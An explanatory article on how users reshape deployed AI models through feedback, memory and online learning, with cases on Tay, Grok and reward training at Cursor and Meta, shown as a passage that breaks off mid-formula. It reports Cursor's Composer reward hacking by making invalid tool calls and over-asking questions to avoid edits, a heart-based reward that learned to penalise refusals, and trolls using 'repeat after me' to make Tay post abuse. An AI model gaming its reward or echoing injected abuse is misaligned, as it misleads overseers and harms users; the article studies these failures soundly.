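# How Users Reshape Deployed AI Through Online Learning, Memory and Feedback

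## What can a user change in an AI that is already in use?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in 2022, keeps changing after the public begins to use it. Some changes come only from its developer, the company or group that trains it and decides what to release. Others come at least partly from its users, the people who use the released system but have no access to its training. Developers can train the system further on users' ratings and conversations, the system can store notes about users and draw on those notes months later, and at least one product adjusts itself to its users' reactions several times a day.

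### Weights, training and release

An AI assistant runs on a model, which is mostly a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights determine how likely the model is to give one response or another to a given input. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives an example of how training sets them. The model has to complete sentences such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Its first guesses are close to random, but training makes repeated small adjustments to the weights, and over millions of sentences the guesses become good. The weights do not store copies of the sentences.

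This early stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Post-training, the later stage, shapes the model's manner and values. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. Staff first train the base model on ideal responses written by people or earlier models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In practice there are several of these scores, called reward signals, and the developer decides how much each one counts.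 OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its guidelines, and whether users like them, so users' tastes can directly influence training.

People usually use an AI model through a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. When a user types a question, the model receives a longer text, of which the question may be only the last few lines. Near the top is the system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that the user usually does not see. All of this must fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, warns that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the system cuts part of it, and the user may not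 know which part the model still receives.

Changing the text given to a model is much quicker than changing its weights. When OpenAI had to withdraw a faulty update to ChatGPT in April 2025, it edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours even though the earlier weights needed no further training.

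A model's weights usually stop changing once it is released. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls the released model a "static artifact" that encounters a huge variety of tasks but learns from none of them. That is a fair description of a single version, but the developer can release new versions under the same name, so a long-term user may be talking to a series of models, each with fixed weights. Between May 2024 and the end of April 2025, for example, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, each with new post-training.

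### Four routes to a lasting change

Most of what a user types has no lasting effect. In one example in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user is tired of hearing both sides. In the reply OpenAI approves of, the assistant agrees to stop giving balanced answers for the rest of the conversation and adds that the user can ask for this again in future conversations.

Only the second offer involves design power, which is the ability to change how a deployed AI behaves from then on, whether or not anyone intends the change. A request whose effect ends with the conversation gives the user no design power. A thumbs-down from someone who is merely annoyed may give them a little, if the developer trains on it.

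A user's actions can have a lasting effect on a deployed AI in four main ways. The developer can retrain the model on users' data. The system can learn online, repeatedly updating its weights within minutes or hours of live use. It can keep a memory of the user by storing notes or past conversations, which it gives the model in later sessions. Or the user can write standing instructions, which the system adds to every conversation.

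| Route | What changes | For whom | How soon | Who checks the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on users' data | The weights, in the next version | Everyone who gets that version | Usually weeks or months | The developer, through automated tests, staff trials and a small trial on users |
| Online learning | The weights, again and again | Everyone who gets the updated model | Minutes or hours | The developer, mostly through automated tests |
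| Memory | Stored text that the system puts before the model | This user | The next conversation | The user, if the user looks |
| Standing instructions | Text that the user writes | This user | At once | The user, within limits that the developer sets |

### A user who wants blunter criticism

A user who shows an assistant drafts of short stories may want it to stop softening its criticism. OpenAI's *Model Spec* likewise asks for a "firm sounding board", and one of its examples of a bad answer praises a haiku without mentioning that the poem ignores the traditional syllable pattern. OpenAI acknowledges, however, that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes, so the user may still get softened criticism. Asking for bluntness will probably help for the rest of that chat.

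A standing instruction is the quickest lasting change a user can make. ChatGPT has a settings field for these instructions, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT custom instructions*, a change there applies immediately to all of the user's chats, including existing ones. A user who wants blunter feedback, for example, can write "Start with the weakest part of the draft, and do not cushion the criticism." This doesn't change the model's weights or affect other users, and nobody at OpenAI has to approve it. The user can test the instruction on a draft and reword it if the critiques are too harsh.

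OpenAI decides in advance how much a user's instruction can change. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules mostly concern serious harm and breaches of the law. The defaults include being direct, being warm and avoiding sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. A user can therefore make the AI blunter. By the same logic, a user can also have it judge a draft more kindly than the draft deserves, at least by asking outright.

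Memory has a similar effect but requires less deliberation from the user. If a user tells ChatGPT to remember that they prefer blunt criticism, the system saves a note. OpenAI says users can ask the assistant what it remembers, tell it to forget an item, or review the saved items in settings. Here too, the user has to do the checking. If they never do, a request for blunt criticism that they meant for short stories could also shape the assistant's comments on a eulogy.

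Neither of these affects other users. To do that, a user has to influence the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. But OpenAI warns on its help page of the same name that if a user who has opted out rates an answer, for example by pressing thumbs-down on a critique full of compliments, the whole conversation around it may still be used for training.

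After that, the rest is up to the developer, which can pool the rating with many others, turn them into a reward signal, and train and test a new version. In 2025, OpenAI's tests included automated evaluations, safety tests and hands-on sessions with expert staff, which the company informally called "vibe checks". The last step was a trial with a small number of users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings counted again, so users' approval could influence both how a version was trained and whether it was released. If the new version is blunter, it is blunter for everyone, including people who enjoyed the compliments. But a user's preference for bluntness may easily be outweighed, because a thumbs-down on its own does not record a reason, and other users give one when a critique is too harsh.

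Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, uses online learning to train its coding model, Composer, on users' live reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning). Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version and distils them into reward signals. It then works out how to adjust all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

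A programmer who wants harsher comments on code does not have to rate anything. Cursor tracks how people respond to the model's work, including how often they send a dissatisfied follow-up, so an irritated "you missed the bug, stop being so polite" could influence training. If enough other people send similar messages, the version that everybody gets that evening may be slightly harsher. But Jackson and colleagues call the training signal noisy and say that progress takes large batches of data, so one programmer's irritation has very little effect. The short cycle also leaves less opportunity for people to try out each version before it ships. Automated tests do most of the checking, and tests of coding skill could easily miss a change in politeness, though Cursor also monitors the model's behaviour for unwanted trends.

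Each version of Cursor's Composer model is frozen while people use it, so the process differs from ordinary retraining in its pace. Changing the weights also doesn't have to change the model for everyone. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. If a firm had its own version, its programmers might reshape the model only for one another.

These routes also overlap, because text that users write can be used to train a model. OpenAI uses information from people's custom instructions to improve its models, for instance by teaching them to follow such instructions "without overdoing it". The short-story writer's private sentence about weak drafts may therefore play a small part in training a later version that strangers use. Dong and colleagues built a method for training the lessons in a text into a model's weights. Their models played simple puzzle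 games and wrote down lessons from their attempts. Each model was then trained to respond without the lessons as it would have responded with them. The models solved more of the puzzles over successive rounds. The experiment used games rather than conversations with users, but nothing obvious in the method would prevent a developer from applying it to notes about people.

How much a user can change depends on their settings and account type. OpenAI has separate controls for training and memory, so a user can turn off one and keep the other. Temporary chats don't create memories, and OpenAI doesn't train on them while they remain temporary. By default, OpenAI also doesn't train on inputs or outputs from business accounts. An employee with such an account could therefore write standing instructions without affecting the next version's weights.

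Users can also influence the developer's goals for its AI. OpenAI reports that public feedback has led to many changes in the *Model Spec* since the first version in 2024. The company revised the document again in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

### Alignment with the designers

People often judge whether an AI has turned out as it should by asking whether it is aligned. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, calls an AI aligned when its goals conform to what its designers want. An AI has a goal, in this sense, if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. To test whether an AI is aligned, one asks whether its designers are happy that it has the goals it has, including any they never planned but approve of on seeing them.

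Dung's definition of misalignment is deliberately narrow. Under it, a chess program that tries to win but keeps losing is weak but not misaligned, and an AI that faithfully serves malicious designers is aligned, though it may be extremely harmful. Dung treats whose values an AI ought to serve as a separate ethical question. Dung stipulates this definition because the field has not agreed on one.

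The concept of alignment is easiest to apply when the people who shape an AI are also the people whose intentions it is supposed to match. If users help shape the AI, those can be different people. For example, thousands of ratings may push an assistant towards a goal that nobody at the company chose and no single user had in mind. To judge whether that assistant is aligned, people first have to decide whether its designers are the company, the users or both.

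## What did Twitter users do to Microsoft's Tay?

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is probably the best-known case of users spoiling an AI after its release. Twitter users got it to post racist tweets. They are usually said to have taught it to be racist in less than a day, but it is harder to establish whether they taught it anything, because Microsoft never published how Tay learned.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

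Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Its research division and Bing team had built the chatbot to talk like a 19-year-old American woman and entertain people aged 18 to 24. They started it off with anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*.

Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes the line "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" from Tay's website, where Microsoft followed it with a promise of a more personal experience. Kati London, a Microsoft researcher, told a reporter much the same, and in the version that Walker (2016) quotes, Tay gets smarter in how it can speak "to you". Read literally, these statements promise that Tay would adapt to each person it talked to, not necessarily that one person's conversations would change its replies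 to everyone else.

Members of /pol/, a board on the website 4chan where people enjoy provoking outsiders, noticed Tay the same morning. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that reconstructed the day from tweets and 4chan posts, dates their first thread about it to 11:00. For several hours they trolled Tay more or less at random, without much success. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on 4chan.

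Tay praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust, called for genocide and insulted Zoe Quinn, a game developer whom online mobs had already harassed for years. Users also abused Tay's photo game, in which it circled a face and added a caption, by sending it a picture of Hitler. Microsoft spent hours deleting tweets, then suspended the account within 16 hours of the launch. By then, Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times.

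Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, apologised on 25 March and wrote that Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, staff accidentally put it back online during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then fell into a loop and told people several times a second that they were too fast and should rest. These messages reached the feeds of more than 200,000 followers before Microsoft took the bot down again. The company never relaunched Tay, but it released a successor, Zo, in December 2016. Other developers have since built chatbots meant to learn from the public while resisting trolls.

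### Echoing and learning

A chatbot echoes a user when it copies the user's words into its reply. It learns from the user when those words change what it writes later in other conversations. Even a program that never changes can echo. The effect of an echo ends with the reply, so it gives the user no design power, even if the tweet is vile and many people see it.

Users got Tay to post many of its worst tweets by telling it to "repeat after me", according to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016). BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one such exchange. A user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such things. The user then told it to "repeat after me", and Tay posted the remark. BuzzFeed News presented the trick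 as a way of teaching Tay hate speech, but the exchange suggests that Tay was only repeating the user's words, since it still avoided the subject when it had to compose its own answer.

Outsiders do not know for certain where the command came from. In March 2016, the technology news site Ars Technica left open whether Microsoft had built it in or Tay had somehow learned it. Exploring Possibility Space guesses that it was a hand-written rule left over from development, partly because it would be odd for a conversational system to learn to obey a direct order. ALICE, an older chatbot that ran on hand-written rules, had a similar command.

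Some offensive tweets do not fit this explanation. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up and added a clapping emoji. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". It also gave two contradictory opinions of Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity. After a reporter for MIT Technology Review asked about pop singers and teased Tay for not answering, it replied with a crude line about Taylor Swift and rape.

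The reply to the reporter is what we would expect if trolls had changed Tay for everybody, but a bot that began with bad material, or one that stitched phrases together without understanding them, could also have produced it. The Gervais reply looks like a case of stitched phrases. Exploring Possibility Space reads it as an ordinary machine-made sentence that links Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and attaches them to the wrong man. "It was made up" is also a stock phrase that could follow a question about almost any event. The contradictory replies about Jenner don't look much like a settled prejudice, though a bot that had absorbed remarks from both sides might also contradict itself.

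Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Trust Case Study 1* (2025) reports that a user told Tay that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that Tay soon tweeted this as fact. The case study doesn't say whom Tay was addressing, so it is unclear whether Tay was loosely echoing the same user's message or had learned the claim and carried it into a conversation with someone else.

MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) describes Tay as reusing text from users and questions whether this counts as learning. The answer makes little difference to whether users had design power. A troll whose stored words Tay later repeated to a stranger would have changed how Tay behaved, whether or not any weights changed.

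Tay's logs, or its answers to the same questions before and after the trolling, could show whether the trolling changed its behavior. The developer of a much smaller chatbot had such logs. In a comment reproduced in Exploring Possibility Space, the developer says the bot became "casually racist" a day or two after its launch. The developer used the logs to trace its remarks about Asians to one particularly hostile user. Months later, the bot had improved but still sometimes made racist remarks.

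Nobody outside Microsoft can trace Tay's tweets in this way. Much of the surviving evidence consists of screenshots of short exchanges, many from the trolls themselves, and a screenshot may leave out an earlier "repeat after me". Exploring Possibility Space at first said that the trolls' phrases had entered Tay's language system and come out again later, but withdrew the claim after a search found no example. That is weak evidence against the usual story, since Microsoft was deleting tweets and the blogger had no access to Tay's code. A commenter on the blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay early on, called it a search engine with no AI in it, but there is no way to check that.

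Trolls pressed Tay to support Gamergate, an online campaign notorious for harassing women in the video game world, and Tay told one of them that it thought it supported the campaign. In one of the clearer shifts in its replies, it then began answering questions about Gamergate with nearly identical condemnations and a line about the equality of all genders. The Washington Post took this as a sign that Tay's team, which included editorial staff, had stepped in, while Exploring Possibility Space treats it as a rule that overrode the rest of the system; under either explanation, Microsoft wrote the answer. Ars Technica found similarly safe, canned replies on other subjects, including Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014.

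Microsoft's explanations changed over the week. Its first statement linked the inappropriate replies to Tay's learning. A spokesperson later blamed users who had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", in a statement quoted in Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*. Lee's apology then referred to an attack on a vulnerability. Only the first explanation clearly implies that Tay had changed. Microsoft declined to tell NPR how it had written the algorithm, according to *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) called it "near-impossible" to determine exactly what had gone wrong.

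Security researchers have since recorded the case with more confidence. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced a catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems, which Microsoft released that October with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The catalogue's *Case Studies Page* lists Tay as a case of poisoning, in which attackers corrupt the data that a system learns from. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, which copies a later version of the entry, adds that trolls used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's data, and that Tay then repeated the abuse unprompted to innocent users.

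Microsoft's part in the catalogue makes the entry somewhat more credible, since people at the company could have known what happened inside Tay. But 11 organisations contributed to the catalogue, and the Tay entry's only source is Lee's apology, which does not explain how Tay learned. Users may well have retrained Tay to produce some of its tweets, but the public evidence doesn't establish this, and the echoes can be explained without it.

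### Should Microsoft have expected it?

In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Lee wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot. According to Lee, Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", for which it took full responsibility. Lee described the attack as coordinated and the work of "a subset of people". Vanian pointed out in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016) that the apology did not explain the oversight.

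The attack on Tay was loosely coordinated. According to a retrospective in the AI Incident Database, a 4chan post linked to Tay's account a few hours after the launch and urged people to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. The early trolling was haphazard, and it became effective because one person stumbled on a trick that anyone could copy.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that the abuse was also foreseeable. They discuss what they call learning software, which changes its own program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software stays the same after developers test, fix and release it, so someone can usually trace an error to its cause. Learning software keeps changing in use, and nobody can be confident of what it will do. They conclude that such software always has a vulnerability of the kind Lee described.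 In their view, a developer may fail to predict the particular attack but should expect some attack to work, and not knowing how a program will behave does not excuse releasing it.

They say Microsoft should have run the experiment in a controlled setting, with volunteers, before letting the public in. They also call human monitoring during the first 24 hours a minimum standard. If staff had blocked the offensive tweets before they appeared, the trolls would have lost their audience and would not have known whether they had succeeded. Reviewing every tweet would have been a lot of work, but feasible. Tay posted 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute, so at five seconds per tweet, eight or nine people working at once could have read them all. The replies would have been slower, which is a real drawback for a chatbot meant to banter.

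Lee answered, in effect, that developers cannot predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes" and have to work with many people, often in public. The attack on Tay was not very new, which makes this answer less reasonable than it would be for a new kind of attack. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, recalled that people had already tricked a Coca-Cola bot. Quinn wrote on Twitter that designers have failed if they do not ask how someone could use their product to hurt people.

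If "repeat after me" produced most of Tay's offensive tweets, Microsoft's failure was more ordinary than Miller and colleagues suppose. A chatbot that never learned anything would have had the same flaw, and a tester could have found it by typing the phrase followed by a slur. That would make the oversight harder to excuse. It would also make Tay weaker evidence for their claim about learning software, which rests more on their general argument than on this case. They hold that developers share responsibility with the people who train such a system, but this leaves open whether Tay's abusers would count among its designers.

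### Why XiaoIce did not go the same way

Microsoft had reason to be optimistic about Tay. Its chatbot XiaoIce, released in China in 2014, had about 40 million users when Tay launched, according to Lee. BuzzFeed News reported that neither XiaoIce nor a similar bot in Japan had run into similar trouble. Some commentators inferred that XiaoIce was a kinder bot or had kinder users.

The comparison shows that a Microsoft chatbot could talk with millions of people without a scandal on this scale, but it can't show why, because the two chatbots' circumstances differed in too many ways. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites reporting on young people in China who messaged XiaoIce on their phones after losing a job or having their heart broken. Someone looking for comfort has little reason to make a chatbot praise Hitler. Tay's users were on Twitter, where strangers could see the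 result and applaud it.

Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* also points out that protections for speech differ between China and the United States. Chinese users could expect more trouble than Americans for offensive political posts, and censorship may have hidden some abuse of XiaoIce. It is also unclear whether XiaoIce had a "repeat after me" command or learned in the same way as Tay. Lee wrote that Microsoft wanted to see whether such an AI would do as well in a "radically different cultural environment", so the company knew that its experience in China might not carry over.

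### Grok in July 2025

Nine years later, another chatbot praised Hitler on the same social network, by then called X. Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers X users who tag it in a post. On 8 July 2025 it wrote antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI apologised late that Friday in a statement on Grok's account.

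According to xAI's statement, which the website *Groks instructies* reproduces, the trouble began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when an update to the software around the model added outdated instructions to the text Grok received. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI switched Grok off on X the next afternoon. The company said the underlying language model was not involved.

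To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to see whether the fault disappeared. It settled on three lines, which Willison (2025) also quotes from the statement: that Grok was not afraid to offend the politically correct, that it should understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response, and that it should reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to give more weight to matching the earlier posts in a thread than to answering responsibly or refusing, so it reinforced any hate speech those posts contained.

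On this account, users influenced Grok without teaching it anything. The model received their posts as part of its input, along with instructions to match them, and the effect did not depend on any change to its weights. xAI deleted the instructions, simulated the threads that had triggered the behavior, and reported that the problem was gone. To someone reading on X, though, Grok would have looked much like Tay, since both seemed to start writing like extremists within a day of encountering them. That pattern alone is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot has learned from its users.

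xAI had an interest in blaming stray instructions rather than its model, and it did not include the results of its ablations in the statement. Morrow and Eadicicco, in *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*, reported that decisions about how xAI trained its models were the likely cause. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the explanation a flimsy excuse and put the episode down to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into Grok. The two accounts can both be partly right, since the same instructions might have done less harm with a differently trained model. And the line about offending the politically correct has nothing to do with mirroring users. xAI's revised instructions warned Grok to assume that people on X were biased, but still told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that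 it could support with evidence.

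## How does a user's reaction become a change in the model?

Unlike Microsoft with Tay, several companies and research groups have described how they turn users' reactions into changes to a model's weights. Most follow roughly the steps Cursor uses for Composer. The product logs a reaction along with the conversation or code around it. The developer then turns the reaction into a reward signal, uses that signal to adjust the weights, and tests the new version before releasing it.

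Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is behaviour that suggests an opinion, such as keeping or deleting code that the model wrote. A user's next message is usually implicit feedback too. Someone who types "no, I wanted a table" is trying to get a better answer rather than to rate the last one, but the message also shows what was wrong.

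### What one thumbs-up does

Developers have traditionally trained models on comparisons, in which a paid rater picks the better of two answers to the same question. Chatbot users usually see only one answer, which they rate with a thumbs up or down or not at all. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for training on these single ratings. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who held that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

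KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of an earlier version, the reference model. Training tries to lower a number called the loss:

```
loss = average over all rated answers of [ λ_y − v(x, y) ]

v(x, y) = λ_D · σ( β · (r − z₀) )    if the user liked the answer
v(x, y) = λ_U · σ( β · (z₀ − r) )    if the user disliked it

r  = log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )
z₀ = KL( π_θ(y′|x) ‖ π_ref(y′|x) )
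```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | The user's prompt and the answer that the user rated |
| y′ | Any answer the model might give to x |
| π_θ(y\|x), π_ref(y\|x) | The probability of answer y to prompt x under the model in training and under the reference model |
| r | How much likelier the answer has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale; 0 means no change |
| z₀ | The reference point: how far the model has moved from the reference model on average, over all the answers it might give |
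| σ | The logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1; σ(0) = 0.5 |
| β | How quickly the effect of a rating levels off; 0.1 is the usual choice |
| λ_D, λ_U | The weights on liked (desirable) and disliked (undesirable) answers, both 1 by default; λ_y is whichever of them applies |

Suppose a user asks whether a short story is ready to send to a magazine. The model can give only two answers, a blunt one with 20% probability and a kind one with 80%. The user gets the blunt answer and gives it a thumbs-up. Before the first adjustment, the model is identical to the reference model, so r and z₀ are both 0. The value v is σ(0), or 0.5, and the loss is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

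Training has to raise r to lower the loss. Initially, the loss falls by β × σ × (1 − σ) = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 for each unit increase in r. A model of this kind gives each answer an internal score and turns the scores into probabilities. A small increase in the blunt answer's score raises r by 0.8 times as much, because the other answer has a probability of 80%. Lowering the kind answer's score by the same amount has the same effect. The loss therefore changes by 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02 per unit change in either score. With a step size of 10, far larger than anyone would use, training raises the blunt answer's score by 0.2 and lowers the kind answer's by 0.2. This multiplies the odds of the blunt answer by e^0.4, or about 1.5, so its probability rises from 20% to 27% and the loss falls to about 0.49. A thumbs-down would have cut the probability to about 14%.

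A real model builds every answer word by word from the same weights, rather than storing a separate score for each complete answer. An adjustment that favours one blunt critique therefore probably favours others too. One person's rating can thus affect what other people read, although each adjustment is tiny and pools many ratings.

The reference point, z₀, discourages crude changes because making the model blunter about everything would raise z₀ along with r, and the loss would barely fall. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same small batch.

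KTO also gives little weight to extreme cases. Once r is 30 above or below z₀, another thumbs-up has less than a fifth of its original effect. That helps when somebody has pressed the wrong button, but it can also prevent the model from learning from accurate feedback that is hard to learn from. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that when users disagree about two answers and the weights are equal, a KTO update favours the majority's choice.

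In experiments on models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights, KTO matched or outperformed a leading method that needs comparisons. With one model, KTO still outperformed that method after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and raised λ_D to compensate. But they made most of their labels by splitting existing comparisons into a good and a bad answer, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public are likely to be messier.

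### Teaching a model when to stay silent

Cursor's code completion model, Tab, learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab tries to predict what they will do next. If it shows a suggestion, they can press the Tab key to accept it or ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

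Bad suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody could guess what the programmer will do next, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing. Cursor could have trained a separate filter to block weak suggestions but chose to change Tab itself through its rewards. In the post's simplified example, Cursor wants Tab to make a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making the suggestion is

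```
0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25
```

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, so Tab should show it, while one with a 10% chance averages −0.15, so Tab should show nothing. The model doesn't need to be given these probabilities. To make Tab show fewer suggestions, Cursor could set the reward to 0.5 for an acceptance and −0.5 for a rejection, which would raise the threshold for showing a suggestion to a 50% chance of acceptance. The actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's length.

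Cursor applies these rewards with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that allows some randomness in the model's choices and makes those that led to higher rewards more likely. The calculation is only valid for choices made by the current version of the model, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version and observe how people use it before updating the model again. Each round of release and observation takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

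The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted 28% more of those it made. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

However, a high acceptance rate can be misleading. GitHub originally tuned its rival product, Copilot, to maximise this rate and found that doing so could favour many short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company now also counts how many accepted characters programmers keep. It releases a new model only after automated tests, trials by its own developers and a live comparison on users.

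### Edits that last and questions that cost nothing

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can edit files and run commands, so a single key press from the user is weak evidence of whether it did a good job. Cursor looks instead at what happens afterwards, such as whether Composer's edits stay in the code. Most tasks are short enough for this feedback to arrive within an hour. Jackson and colleagues say they train on feedback from real programmers because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer.

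Cursor measured what its five-hour cycle had done for Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares them:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

The gains in quality are small, and Cursor did not publish the number of users or the margins of error.

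Cursor also describes two cases of reward hacking, in which the model raised its reward in a way the company did not want. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. At first, Cursor discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. An invalid call therefore let Composer avoid the negative reward it could get for failing a hard task, and it learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

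In the other, subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalized for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants some of these questions, since a vague request can easily lead to the wrong edit. But the reward function did not discourage asking too many, and without a correction Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

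Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely to occur but also more likely to be caught, because real users want their work done and notice failures that a benchmark can miss. This is plausible for the broken calls. It is less convincing for the questions, since a programmer may simply answer a question that looks sensible, and that problem became clear only from a chart of Composer's editing rate.

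### What Meta got by rewarding hearts

Meta has tried something similar on a general chatbot. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, also considered thumbs but chose hearts, partly because hearts best predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week.

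Hearts are too rare to use directly, because nearly every answer the chatbot writes in training would go unrated. The researchers therefore trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how likely a message is to get a heart. They trained it on a million messages and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that it had enough examples to learn from. The reward model was good at predicting how users would respond to a chatbot overall. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts from real users.

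They then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three used the same reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
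| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1.28 hearts per thousand messages instead of 1. The smaller increase is much less certain, and the true figure could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 19%. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that they maintained helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell in their results.

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also began to say goodbye too often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, and the reward model learned this pattern. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

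The reward model also tended to penalise refusals, even appropriate ones, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues tried to filter this bias out of the data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. Around the same time, OpenAI had trouble with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

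### Learning from what the user says next

A heart or thumb rating applies to a whole answer and doesn't show which part prompted it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, get more detail from the user's next message. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer YES or NO. The model replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only."

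The researchers go back to the original question and show the same model the complaint as well, labelled as a future message that should guide its answer. They don't ask it to write anything new. They check how likely each word of the old answer would have been if the model had known what was coming. For each word or piece of a word, the training signal is

```
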